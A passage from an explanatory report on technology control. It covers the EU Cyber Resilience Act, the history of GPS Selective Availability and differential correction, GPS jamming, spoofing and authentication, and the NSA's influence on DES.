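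Much of the Act's effect depends on how companies prove that they comply. Most makers can assess their own products, but makers of some riskier ones, such as firewalls, must pay an outside body to assess their products. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed Common Criteria evaluations and found none satisfactory, because evaluators tended to please the companies paying them and faced no real sanctions for poor work. European authorities can test products themselves, order them off the market and fine their makers, powers the Common Criteria bodies lacked.

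Schneier's objection to standards may be harder to answer. He boasted that, for any general security standard, he could design an insecure product that met it, and he argued that a standard specific enough to prevent this would soon be out of date. The first European standard supporting the Act appeared on November 18, 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, less than 13 months before manufacturers must comply.

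## The deliberate error in civilian GPS

The U.S. Defense Department owned the GPS satellites, so it could control satellite navigation more simply than the European Union can regulate products that other people design and sell. From March 1990 to May 2000, apart from interruptions for military operations, the department added a deliberate error, called Selective Availability, to the civilian signal. It didn't need any manufacturer's consent, but it couldn't stop users from measuring the error and subtracting it.

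### How a receiver finds its position

Every GPS satellite broadcasts the time, its position in orbit, and a code, which is a fixed sequence of pulses that the receiver can also generate. *GPS and the Limits of Control* (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026) explains that the receiver shifts its own copy of the code in time until it lines up with the satellite's. The size of the shift is the signal's travel time. Radio waves travel about 30 centimeters in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so the travel time gives the distance to the satellite. A signal from a satellite directly overhead, about 20,000 kilometers up, takes 67 thousandths of a second to arrive.

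The distance to one satellite places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around that satellite. Distances to three satellites narrow this down to a single point near the earth's surface. The receiver needs a fourth satellite because its clock is cheap and slightly wrong. If that clock is off by a millionth of a second, every distance is wrong by the same 300 meters, and with four measurements the receiver can calculate the error and remove it. It can't do this for an error in a satellite's clock, which affects only the distance to that satellite.

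GPS originally had two codes. The civilian code repeats every millisecond and has about a thousand possible alignments, so a receiver can try them all in a fraction of a second. The military code takes a week to repeat and has about 6 trillion alignments, so a receiver has to know roughly where in the sequence to start. Military receivers therefore locked on to the civilian code first and then switched to the military one. This dependence later made it harder for the military to jam the civilian signal.

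### Why the Pentagon added an error

The designers expected the civilian code to be accurate to about 100 meters and the military code to about 10. Tests of the first satellites showed a much smaller gap, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995). In the late 1970s, a study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended limiting civilian accuracy to 300 to 500 meters. The Pentagon first set the limit at 500 meters, then announced in June 1983 that it would provide 100-meter accuracy. It did this with Selective Availability, which it switched on in March 1990.

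Selective Availability had two parts. One, called dither, varied the time kept by each satellite's clock. The other, called epsilon, falsified the orbital data, so that a receiver calculated the wrong position for the satellite. The errors changed in a way that looked random, but a military receiver with the right key could calculate and remove them.

The National Research Council calculated how much the deliberate error reduced GPS accuracy. Selective Availability typically made the measured distance to a satellite wrong by 24 meters, equivalent to a clock error of 80 nanoseconds. The next largest error, 7 meters, came from the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere, which delays the signal. Unintended errors in the clock and orbit data added 3.6 meters, and three other sources added less than 2 meters each. Because the errors are independent, they combine as the square root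 of the sum of their squares, for a total of 25.3 meters with Selective Availability and 8.1 without it. The typical arrangement of satellites in the sky makes the error in horizontal position twice as large. Doubling it again gives the radius that contains about 95 percent of a receiver's readings, which was 101 meters with Selective Availability and 33 without.

The Pentagon protected the military code by encrypting it. Without the key, a receiver can't generate the matching copy it needs to line up with the signal and measure distance. Encryption also makes the military signal very hard to forge. Selective Availability, by contrast, still gave everyone a measurement, and anyone who could find out its error at a given moment could correct it without the key.

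### Measuring the error and subtracting it

The method, called differential correction, needs a receiver at a precisely known position. Suppose a harbor authority puts one on a pier and a fishing boat is a few kilometers away. Satellite A's signal leaves 80 nanoseconds later than its timestamp, so it seems to have taken longer to arrive and the satellite seems 24 meters farther away than it is. Satellite B's signal leaves 50 nanoseconds early, so the satellite seems 15 meters closer than it is.

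| | Satellite A | Satellite B |
|---|---|---|
| True distance to the pier | 21,000,000 m | 23,000,000 m |
| Distance the pier measures | 21,000,024 m | 22,999,985 m |
| Correction the pier broadcasts | subtract 24 m | add 15 m |
| Distance the boat measures | 21,003,024 m | 22,999,985 m − 1,000 m = 22,998,985 m |
| Boat's distance after correction | 21,003,000 m | 22,999,000 m |

The pier station has its own position on record and receives data on where the satellites should be, so it can calculate the true distance to each one and compare it with the distance it measures. It broadcasts the differences by radio, and the boat uses them to correct its own measurement for each satellite it uses. Nobody on the pier or the boat has to know the secret pattern, or even whether an error came from the clock or the orbit data.

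A correction becomes less accurate farther from the station because a false orbit affects the distance to the satellite differently in different places. Systems that cover large areas solve this by using many stations to calculate a separate orbit correction for each satellite. Corrections also go out of date. The National Research Council calculated that, to keep the clock part of the correction accurate to 20 centimeters, a station had to update it about every 10 seconds with Selective Availability on, but only about every 22 minutes with it off. Selective Availability therefore made corrections more expensive to provide but did not prevent them.

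Nearby receivers also share natural errors, such as the signal's delay in the ionosphere, and the correction removes those too. Pace and colleagues put the accuracy of a corrected civilian signal at 5 to 10 meters or better, while the military service was accurate to about 20 meters. A civilian with a correction could therefore get a more accurate position than a soldier who had the key but no correction. Encryption still kept outsiders from using the military code, but it no longer gave American forces an advantage in accuracy.

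### Soldiers, businesses and the aviation agency

The military itself soon needed accurate civilian receivers. When the Gulf War began in 1991, American forces had only 550 portable military receivers for troops on foot, according to Porteous and Kaplan. The Pentagon bought 10,000 civilian receivers from Trimble and 3,000 from Magellan. Soldiers also asked their parents to mail them receivers, which they taped to their vehicles. Nearly 90 percent of the GPS receivers in the war were commercial, according to RAND's *The Global Positioning System*, the full report that Pace and colleagues summarized.

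RAND and the National Research Council both report that the Pentagon switched the error off for the war, although Porteous and Kaplan write as though these troops had to use the degraded signal. The error applied worldwide, so switching it off for American soldiers also switched it off for Iraqi ones, even though the Pentagon had built Selective Availability for war. The Pentagon switched the error off again for the first operations in Haiti.

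Commercial users paid to get around the error. A receiver that could use corrections cost several hundred dollars more than an ordinary one. *Report From Mr. Michael Dyment, Booz Allen & Hamilton* (1995) listed monthly fees of $50 to $150 for corrections good to about a meter and $250 to $500 for the most precise services. About a dozen firms already made a living by improving the signal, and according to Washington Technology's *Another Clash Over Territory In Outer Space* (1994), they feared the government would take over their market.

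The National Research Council also commissioned Dyment, a consultant, to forecast the North American market for GPS products and services. It gives the totals for 1994 to 2003 as $42 billion with the error and $64 billion without it. The $22 billion difference became a standard argument for ending Selective Availability, but it came from a model, and RAND was less sure that accuracy mattered so much to buyers. RAND thought falling prices did far more to drive sales and that the net effect of ending the error was unclear.

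In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) awarded a $475 million contract for the Wide Area Augmentation System. Ground stations across the country would measure the errors in the GPS signal, and satellites in fixed positions above the equator would broadcast corrections to aircraft. The FAA was now paying to remove an error that the Defense Department was inserting. The Coast Guard was building a similar network of radio beacons for ships.

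The National Research Council found that the FAA would have needed a system like the one it had contracted for even without Selective Availability, because GPS alone did not meet the agency's requirements for availability and for warnings about faulty signals. The deliberate error did make the system harder to run, because frequent corrections took up space in the broadcast that the FAA could have used for safety information.

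### What the error protected against

Pentagon representatives defended the error to the National Research Council by arguing that an adversary was much more likely to use the plain civilian signal than to set up differential corrections, which took more skill. If an enemy did set up a correction station, American forces could find and destroy it or jam its broadcasts.

The committee replied that an enemy sophisticated enough to build GPS-guided weapons could also install a correction station. The equipment was small and cheap, and a team could set it up in less than an hour. The team could make it hard to find by broadcasting at low power or in very short bursts. Commercial and government services already offered accuracy close to 1 meter in most populated parts of the world, and Russia's rival system, GLONASS, had no deliberate error. The committee concluded that relying on Selective Availability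 was "a strategy that ultimately will fail".

RAND studied how much Selective Availability, the deliberate error, would reduce the damage an enemy could do, and found that it depended on the weapon and the target. Half of the Scud missiles fired at a target 300 kilometers away would land more than about 730 meters from it. GPS guidance would reduce that distance by about 20 percent, but the degraded signal would do almost as well as the accurate one, because most of the missile's inaccuracy came from shutting off the engine and re-entering the atmosphere. A cruise missile steers all the way to the target, so the signal's accuracy mattered more. Selective Availability protected small, hardened targets that a missile had to hit almost exactly, but it gave little protection to airfields or ports and almost none against chemical or biological weapons.

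RAND found no compelling reason to keep the error on or turn it off in peacetime. One practical argument it reported for leaving the error on was that once pilots, ship captains and businesses depended on an accurate signal, a president would find it politically difficult to degrade it again, even in a crisis. Some allied governments might also have preferred to keep the error because it encouraged people to use local correction networks that those governments controlled.

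RAND was firmer on timing, advising against ending the error without warning and a transition period, because the military needed time to develop ways to deny GPS to an enemy and to negotiate agreements with other countries. It thought the debate over Selective Availability had distracted from that more important work.

### From the 1996 directive to May 2000

Congress would let the Pentagon keep using Selective Availability for a while, but only if it planned a replacement. Under a provision reprinted in the U.S. Congress' *Defense Authorization Conference Report*, the Pentagon would have to stop after May 1, 1996, unless it submitted a plan to acquire other ways of denying GPS to hostile forces.

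In March 1996 President Clinton committed the United States to ending the deliberate error, called Selective Availability, by 2006, with annual reviews starting in 2000. The same directive ordered measures to prevent hostile use of GPS. It also responded to foreign governments, which had little confidence in a system that the American military openly degraded. A study ordered by Congress, reported by Lopez in Flight International, found that Selective Availability added to doubts about whether the United States would keep offering GPS to the world.

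Clinton announced the end of the error on May 1, 2000, in the first year of the reviews and six years before his deadline. *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (Clinton, 2000) says that the Defense Secretary had recommended the decision and that threat assessments predicted minimal harm to national security. The military had also shown that it could deny GPS signals in a particular region. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) mentions a theory that the decision was meant to help Vice President Al Gore's presidential campaign. That might explain the exact date, but a plan to end the error had been in place for four years.

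The change took effect shortly after midnight in Washington. The government had predicted that civilian receivers would be accurate to within 20 meters. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reports that in the first few hours, an ordinary commercial receiver at an Air Force support center had a typical horizontal error of 2.8 meters.

In September 2007 the government decided to buy the next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the equipment for Selective Availability. The official page *Selective Availability* presents this as making the 2000 decision permanent. A president who wanted to reverse that decision couldn't easily add the feature to satellites already in orbit.

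### Regional jamming and M-code

The first part of the replacement was jamming, or broadcasting noise on the frequency receivers use. Selective Availability made the signal worse everywhere, whereas a jammer blocks it only around a battlefield. Arthur Money, the Pentagon official who explained the change in 2000, said "we believe this approach is more effective than worldwide degradation". Jamming also defeats differential correction, because a correction is useless to a receiver that can't pick up the satellites.

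The civilian and military codes shared a frequency, so a jammer strong enough to block an enemy's receivers might also interfere with American ones nearby. The military code could withstand about ten times as much jamming as the civilian one. That helped receivers already tracking the military code, but one switched on inside the jammed area had no civilian signal to help it find that code. In 1995 the National Research Council recommended receivers that could lock on to the military code directly. The committee thought the technology already existed and that the military could, in less than three years, develop procedures and train troops to work under jamming.

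The longer-term answer was a new military signal called M-code. The old signals concentrate their power at the center of the frequency band, while M-code puts its power into two peaks, one on each side. American forces can jam the center, where the civilian signal is, and still use M-code.

The Pentagon needed money to modernize military GPS while budgets were shrinking, and Porteous and Kaplan conclude that it used the growth of civilian GPS to win support. Under a 1997 agreement, the Transportation Department would pay for a second civilian signal while the Defense Department looked into a new signal of its own. The civilian code would not appear on the second frequency until the new military capability was working.

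M-code requires new satellites, new receivers in aircraft, ships and missiles, and ground software to control the signals. The ground program was called the Next Generation Operational Control System, or OCX. Ars Technica's *Pentagon pulls the plug on one of the military's most troubled space programs* (2026) reports that Raytheon won the contract in 2010 and was supposed to finish in 2016 for $3.7 billion. The Space Force accepted the system only in July 2025, then found serious problems when it tested OCX with the satellites and the rest of the GPS equipment.

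The Pentagon canceled the OCX program on April 17, 2026, after spending about $6.27 billion. According to the U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026), the problems would have put existing military and civilian GPS services at risk. The Space Force will keep upgrading the current control system. Lockheed Martin manages that system, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system, citing ‘insurmountable’ challenges* (2026). The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, had expected OCX to provide full M-code operations, which the military now has to get from those upgrades.

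### Whether the restriction was futile or bought time

There are good reasons to call Selective Availability futile. The Pentagon switched it off during the largest American war of the period. Civilians could buy corrections that made their positions more accurate than those from the military service, and the government was paying for a national correction system five years before the error ended. RAND suspected that the error had encouraged some users to adopt differential corrections sooner, which would mean that the restriction helped spread the technology used to get around it.

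Porteous and Kaplan, who are interested in the case for its lessons about AI, argue that the restriction was not a failure. In their view, it held for the years it took to develop jamming and plan M-code, and the government lifted it after finding something better. The 1995 studies support part of this. The National Research Council wanted the Pentagon to stop relying on the error, but called the Pentagon's existing countermeasures inadequate. Even on the Council committee's optimistic estimate, the military would not have been ready to fight under jamming until about 1998.

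The argument is much stronger for the second half of the 1990s than for the first. Countermeasures were still inadequate in 1995, five years after the Pentagon switched the error on. Real progress came after Congress demanded a plan and Clinton set a deadline. The Pentagon could have developed jammers without degrading the civilian signal, and RAND argued that it would need them whatever it decided about Selective Availability. So the error at most reduced the risk while the military worked on a replacement, and didn't make that replacement possible.

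How much the deliberate error reduced that risk depends on whether any enemy in those years wanted an accurate signal but couldn't arrange a correction. The Pentagon thought such enemies were the most likely kind, but neither study identified one. The NRC and RAND agreed that the protection was shrinking, and RAND estimated that weapons using differential corrections could appear within 12 to 18 months.

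The error mostly hurt civilians, who bought correction services or put up with a poor signal. It caused the Pentagon little trouble, except with troops who used civilian receivers, and that may be why the Pentagon took so long to prepare an alternative.

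## Safety and authentication of the open GPS signal

When the government ended Selective Availability in May 2000, civilians got a much more accurate signal, but it was as easy to block or forge as before. A GPS satellite's signal reaches the ground at about 10⁻¹⁶ watts, so a weak transmitter on the same frequency can drown it out. The government publishes the format of the civilian signal so that any company can build a receiver, which also lets people build transmitters that imitate a satellite. Unlike the encrypted military signal, the civilian signal contains nothing that lets a receiver tell a real satellite from an imitation.

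### Jamming and spoofing

*Vulnerability Assessment of the Transportation Infrastructure Relying on the Global Positioning System* (2001), a study by the Transportation Department's Volpe research center, cites estimates that a one-watt airborne jammer could make a receiver 10 kilometers away lose the satellites, and could keep a receiver that had just been switched on from finding them at 85 kilometers. The distances differ because a receiver needs a signal four to ten times stronger, relative to the noise, to find a satellite than to keep tracking it.

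Spoofing means sending false navigation signals that a receiver accepts as real. The spoofer imitates the satellites' codes at slightly higher power and shifts their timing, so the receiver locks on to the forgery and calculates a false position. Spoofing is harder to notice than jamming because a spoofed receiver seems to work normally, whereas a jammed one usually stops giving a position.

Jamming can also make a receiver report false positions. In a laboratory test that the Volpe Center describes, the position given by a certified aviation receiver drifted 1,000 feet off before the receiver lost the signal and raised a warning. Ten seconds later, with the jammer still on, it withdrew the warning and gave positions 2,000 feet off for about 20 seconds. The receiver was within its specification, because an error of that size was acceptable for the phases of flight it was set to.

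### How aviation checks GPS

Aviation regulators set such tolerances because they require integrity, meaning that a pilot gets a warning within a fixed time if the position may be wrong by more than a fixed amount, called the alert limit. The Volpe Center lists requirements from the FAA, which certifies navigation equipment in the United States, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets global standards.

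| Phase of flight | Alert limit | Time to alert |
|---|---|---|
| Over the ocean | 7.4 km | 2 minutes |
| En route over land | 3.7 km | 1 minute |
| Near an airport | 1.9 km | 30 seconds |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 560 m | 10 seconds |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m horizontally, 10–15 m vertically | 6 seconds |
| Category III precision approach, for the worst visibility | 15.5 m horizontally, 5.3 m vertically | 1 second |

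In the first four phases, the probability of an error beyond the limit without a timely warning must not exceed one in 10 million per hour. GPS alone can't meet these requirements, so the FAA relies on two additional checks.

The simpler one, receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), takes place inside the receiver. Suppose one satellite's clock has drifted by 300 nanoseconds, which makes its distance wrong by 90 meters. With only four satellites, the minimum for a position, the receiver can always find a position that fits all four distances, so it can't detect the error. With a fifth satellite, no position fits all the distances, and the receiver can warn the pilot. With a sixth, it can leave out each satellite in turn. The remaining five agree only when the faulty one is missing, so the receiver can identify it and continue without it.

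The other check is the FAA's Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS). It broadcasts corrections and estimates of how large the remaining errors could be. The aircraft's receiver uses these estimates and the arrangement of the satellites to calculate a protection level, which the FAA's *WAAS Terms and Definitions* describes as a region assured to contain the indicated position. The receiver then compares the protection level with the alert limit.

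For one common type of approach, the limits are 40 meters horizontally and 50 meters vertically. Suppose a receiver calculates protection levels of 15 and 28 meters, so the pilot can continue. Then a satellite drops out of view and the vertical level rises to 55 meters. The receiver has to withdraw the guidance, even if the actual error is only 2 meters, because it can no longer guarantee that the error is below 50. Approaches down to 200 feet above the ground have a tighter vertical limit of 35 meters, according to the FAA's *WAAS PAN Report 90*.

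The FAA certified WAAS for safety-critical use in July 2003. If the signal becomes faulty, WAAS must alert the aircraft within 6.2 seconds, according to Inside GNSS's *FAA Publishes WAAS Performance Standard, LPV Approach Procedures*. The same article reports that no vertical error above 12 meters had been observed since the system entered service.

Both checks protect against accidental faults, but neither works well against an attacker. RAIM compares the satellite signals with each other, so it won't detect a spoofer who forges all of them consistently. WAAS ground stations measure the real signals, so they can't detect a false one that reaches only an aircraft hundreds of kilometers away. Bernard Peters had drawn the same distinction between accidents and attacks for shared computers in 1967.

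### Users without an integrity rule

Most other users had no rule like the FAA's. Phone companies adopted GPS in the late 1980s to keep their networks synchronized, and by 2001 it was their most common source of precise time. According to the Volpe Center, they chose it because a good GPS timing unit cost well under $10,000, while a cesium atomic clock cost $40,000 to $60,000. They also kept cheaper rubidium or quartz clocks that could hold the time accurately enough for a week to a month if GPS failed. Power industry representatives told the Volpe Center that GPS was not critical to running the grid safely and that they saw no need for a backup.

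Since 2018 the European Union has required high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official time. But a trader can meet this accuracy standard with an ordinary GPS receiver that would accept a forged signal.

The Coast Guard's correction beacons could warn ships within 6 seconds that a correction was unreliable, but in 2001 the proposed certification standards for marine receivers were not yet in effect. The June 1995 grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had already shown the danger. Its GPS antenna cable came loose on a voyage from Bermuda to Boston. The receiver switched to estimating the position from speed and heading, and indicated this only with a few small letters on its display. The autopilot followed the estimate for more than a day, until the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. The Volpe Center also blames the crew,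 who didn't check their other working instruments.

The Coast Guard shut down the last of its GPS correction beacons in 2020. Ending Selective Availability had removed much of the need for corrections, but the shutdown also ended the beacons' warnings about faulty satellite signals.

### The Volpe warning and the missing backup

In 1996 the FAA planned to retire all of its ground-based navigation aids by 2010, leaving only GPS and systems that improved it. A presidential commission on critical infrastructure identified this plan as a major vulnerability in 1997, and the White House ordered the Volpe study the following year. Aviation Today's *How Vulnerable Is GPS* (2001) reports that security concerns in the government delayed the study's publication for many months. The Transportation Department released it on September 10, 2001.

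The study concluded that for some critical uses GPS "cannot serve as a sole source for position location or precision timing". It recommended backups wherever a failure could threaten lives or cause major economic or environmental damage. An existing radio beacon, an accurate clock or a practiced procedure might be enough.

The FAA had already changed its plan in January 1999, when it decided to keep about 600 of its standard radio beacons, 500 instrument landing systems and 280 simpler beacons. These were enough to support instrument flights at about 2,400 airports, so airliners had a backup to GPS.

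The best backup candidate for everyone else was Loran-C, a network of Coast Guard ground transmitters. Its signals were far stronger than those of GPS and much harder to jam. The Volpe Center wanted the government to continue modernizing Loran-C until it had decided whether to use it as a backup. In its action plan, the Transportation Department promised to finish evaluating the long-term need for Loran-C.

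An expert panel then recommended an improved version, eLoran, as the national backup in 2006, and the Department of Homeland Security said in 2008 that it would adopt it. But the next administration called Loran-C obsolete and estimated that ending it would save $190 million over five years. The Coast Guard turned off the American signal in February 2010. In 2018 Congress told the Transportation Department to set up a land-based backup for timing within two years, if it received the money, but the deadline passed without one.

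Britain is now trying to revive the idea for shipping. Its government wants the International Maritime Organization to approve eLoran for commercial ships' navigation systems, according to *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) by RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for GPS backups.

### Interference with aircraft

The most consistent figures come from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, which collects data that aircraft record automatically. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives 39.9 losses of the GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and 57.1 in 2025, a provisional figure that may rise as more data arrive. From August 2021 to December 2025, IATA counted about 1.5 million losses in 30.7 million flights.

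These figures are for signal losses, not flights affected, and one aircraft can lose the signal several times. They also leave out most spoofing, because a spoofed receiver still has a signal. IATA is still developing a way to count those cases.

IATA relies on airline reports to track spoofing. Its *GPS Signal Interference* (2025) lists 36,253 interference reports from January 2023 to September 2024, of which 10,497 concerned spoofing. That is 0.77 reports per 1,000 flights, a tiny fraction of the rate of recorded losses. The two programs may not cover the same flights, but the gap is so large that crews almost certainly don't report most interference. IATA (2026) found that reported spoofing rose 193 percent between 2023 and 2025, and reported jamming rose 67 percent. Part of the increase may reflect pilots learning to recognize spoofing.

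Spoofing can affect an aircraft long after it leaves the area where it occurs. In IATA's data from about 370,000 flights, receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover from interference. False positions can also trigger false warnings that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, or prevent real ones. Airlines can still fly safely because crews can use other instruments and the beacons that the FAA and its foreign counterparts kept.

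### Interference with ships

Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, measured spoofing from the positions that ships broadcast to avoid collisions. Larger ships must carry a transponder that sends out their GPS position, so a spoofed ship broadcasts a false location. The researchers collected data on more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025. They flagged a position if it was on land, was more than 5 kilometers from the position predicted by the ship's earlier movement, or implied a speed above 60 knots. They counted an episode only if at least 70 percent of the positions in a 30-minute window were flagged.

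This produced 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels. Because a single ship might have a broken transponder or a crew falsifying its location, the researchers then looked for places where several ships showed the problem together. They found 31 such areas, 22 of which had strong evidence of spoofing. Independent reports supported the finding in 13 of those 22.

The method misses short episodes and small displacements, so the true number is probably higher. It also can't identify who sent the signals, and it doesn't cover jamming, which leaves gaps in the data instead of false tracks. But the researchers found the same false track in the Red Sea in January 2025 that the container ship *MSC Antonia* showed before it ran aground there that May, with the latitude matching to the fifth decimal place. Salvage crews took more than five weeks to free the ship.

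The war with Iran that began in February 2026 worsened interference in the Persian Gulf. In August, UKMTO, the British office that collects security reports from merchant ships, noted in its *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) that reports of interference were below their March peak and that missiles and drones were the greater concern. According to Harding's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026), by November jamming was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day near the Strait of Hormuz, and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

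GPS interference has also affected ships in peaceful waters. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes interference with seven ships approaching Long Beach one night in January. Goward also writes for the foundation that campaigns for GPS backups, but Raymaker and colleagues independently found signs of spoofing in the Gulf of Mexico, where almost 200 ships appeared to jump at the same time on December 31, 2024.

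### Authentication in Galileo and GPS

The Volpe Center had advised the Transportation Department to work with the Pentagon so that anti-spoofing technology would be available to civilians "should the need arise". Galileo, the European Union's counterpart to GPS, was the first satellite system to offer such technology to the public worldwide. Its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) began regular service in July 2025, after almost four years of public testing.

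Each participating Galileo satellite attaches a short tag to the data it broadcasts about its orbit and clock. It calculates the tag with a secret key, which it releases about 30 seconds later. The receiver stores the data and tag, then uses the key to check that they match. A forger can't produce a valid tag for altered data while the key is secret, and receivers reject new tags made with the key after its release. Receivers also check that the key belongs to a sequence that Galileo's operators have digitally signed, and they need a roughly correct clock to know when a tag has come too late.

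OSNMA protects the data but not the timing of the pulses that a receiver uses to measure distance. An attacker can record the real signals and rebroadcast them with a delay, and the tags will still be valid.

Chimera, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed for a newer civilian GPS signal, is meant to make the signal harder to fake. It replaces small parts of the ranging code with secret markers, and the satellite later releases the key that shows where they were. The receiver then checks its stored copy of the signal for them. A receiver that relies only on the satellites could authenticate the signal about every three minutes, which is too slow for an aircraft on approach, but one with a data link could do so within seconds. The Air Force launched an experimental satellite, NTS-3, in August 2025 to test Chimera and other technologies. The operational GPS satellites don't broadcast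 Chimera.

Few users have been required to adopt authentication. European rules call for it in the newest tachographs, the devices that record truck drivers' working hours. In aviation, the only improvements to aircraft equipment that IATA lists are receivers that use several frequencies and satellite systems. These are harder to jam than GPS-only receivers, but they don't verify where a signal came from.

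### Who is answerable for accidents

A simple explanation for this pattern is that safeguards appear where one body is answerable for accidents. The FAA runs air traffic control and certifies aircraft equipment, so it would be blamed for a crash caused by a bad GPS position, and it can keep unsafe receivers out of the cockpit. It required integrity checks, built WAAS and kept its radio beacons. No single body had that responsibility for all of phones, power, finance and shipping, and Loran-C, the backup that would have served them all, was shut down. The Coast Guard would have paid for Loran-C while phone companies and other private users got much of the benefit.

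Aviation also needed integrity more than most uses of GPS. An aircraft descending through cloud can hit the ground within seconds of a bad reading, while a ship in open water usually has time to check its radar. This difference probably explains why the FAA's time limits are so short, but it doesn't explain why ships lacked an effective check near the coast, where the *Royal Majesty* and the *MSC Antonia* ran aground.

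The Coast Guard fits the explanation less well. It is responsible for safety in American waters and provided integrity warnings, but it later shut down the beacons that sent them. Phone companies kept backup clocks without a safety regulator, because they would lose their own service if their timing failed. The tachograph rule is more about enforcing limits on working hours than preventing navigation accidents. Truck drivers have a reason to falsify their records, and the authorities that check them can require a device that is harder to fool.

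Aircraft also remain vulnerable to spoofing, even though the FAA is accountable for airline accidents. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, published in November 2026, concludes that the FAA still has more to do. IATA considers military forces the largest source of deliberate interference with civil aviation, and the FAA has no authority over foreign militaries. It could require receivers to authenticate GPS signals, but only if the satellites broadcast signals that can be authenticated. The Space Force operates those satellites and isn't accountable for airline accidents.

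## Government influence over encryption research and standards

The digital signatures that let a receiver trust Galileo's keys come from academic research that the NSA tried to restrain in the late 1970s. Before then the agency had little to restrain, because designing and breaking ciphers took large staffs and expensive computers, and the few companies that sold cipher machines were mostly Swiss. When Admiral Inman became director of the NSA in 1977, he was puzzled that professors cared about encryption. He told Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who wrote a history of the dispute for Stanford's alumni magazine, that the only early buyers of encryption besides governments were drug dealers.

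Banks and civilian agencies had begun to need encryption too. The only people in the United States who could evaluate a cipher for them worked for the National Security Agency, which also read foreign messages.

### The making of DES

In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards decided that federal agencies should have one standard cipher for unclassified data, and it asked the NSA to help evaluate candidates. A public request for designs in 1973 drew few replies. A second, in August 1974, drew a design from IBM, which had already sold a cipher to protect cash machine transactions. The NSA gave the leader of IBM's team a security clearance and worked with him on the design.

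The resulting Data Encryption Standard (DES) encrypts a message 64 bits at a time, in 16 rounds. Each round mixes half of the block with part of the key and passes the result through eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The rest of DES only moves bits around and adds them, which an attacker could undo with simple algebra. Its security therefore depends on the design of the tables and on there being too many possible keys for an attacker to try them all.

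The National Bureau of Standards adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. IBM's original version had a 128-bit key, but DES had a 56-bit key, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). IBM had also revised the cipher's substitution tables after consulting the NSA. Critics led by Martin Hellman and Whitfield Diffie of Stanford, who had just published the first public account of public-key cryptography, thought the key was too short. Some also suspected that the tables contained a trapdoor, a secret shortcut known only to the NSA.

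### The 56-bit key

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) describes an August 1976 workshop on whether anyone could build a machine to try every key. The National Bureau of Standards said its own computers would need 17,000 years. Most participants thought a special machine would cost $10 million to $12 million, take two to ten years to build, and then need six months to ten years to try all the keys. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day.

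In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, ended the argument over key length with a machine that cost less than $250,000. It tested about 90 billion keys a second and cracked a test message in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so small differences in key length matter a great deal.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time for the 1998 machine to try them all |
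|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 280 trillion | 52 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

Corrigan-Gibbs, drawing on declassified documents, reports that the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that the two compromised on 56.

The Senate committee gave a gentler account in 1978, finding that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and that IBM had made all the decisions itself. The committee's unclassified summary doesn't mention any bargaining over 48 bits. The next year Inman said it was "totally false" that the agency had tampered with DES to weaken it, a denial Corrigan-Gibbs considers misleading at best. The scholar Jay Stowsky, quoted in Gizmodo, goes further and describes a deal in which the NSA helped IBM in return for reviewing its publications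 and controlling the key length.

The committee was right about how long DES would last. Most of the scientists it consulted thought the cipher would be adequate for at least five to ten years, and 21 years passed before anyone publicly built a machine to break it. The government kept DES in use for most of that time partly because DES users wanted it. In the mid-1980s the NSA announced that it would stop endorsing DES products after 1988 and offer classified designs instead, but banks objected to the cost of replacing their equipment.

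### The altered tables

At a second workshop, in September 1977, IBM declined to disclose all the criteria behind its design. It said that the NSA's tests had revealed sensitive information and that the agency had asked it to keep quiet. People who already suspected a trapdoor took this as confirmation.

The explanation came 13 years later, in 1990, when two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for differences that appear in the encrypted versions more often than chance would allow, which reveal information about the key. The attack was very effective against some ciphers but worked badly against DES, because its tables spread the differences very evenly. Biham and Shamir needed about 140 trillion chosen messages to break DES, and far fewer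 when they replaced its tables with random ones.

Nobody has published a trapdoor in the Data Encryption Standard (DES). In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of its designers at IBM, wrote that the team had known about differential cryptanalysis since 1974 and had designed the cipher's substitution tables to resist it. IBM kept this secret after talking to the NSA, which did not want to reveal a method that worked against many other ciphers. The National Research Council gives the NSA some of the credit for the stronger design, while the Senate Intelligence Committee says the agency helped only "indirectly" with the tables.

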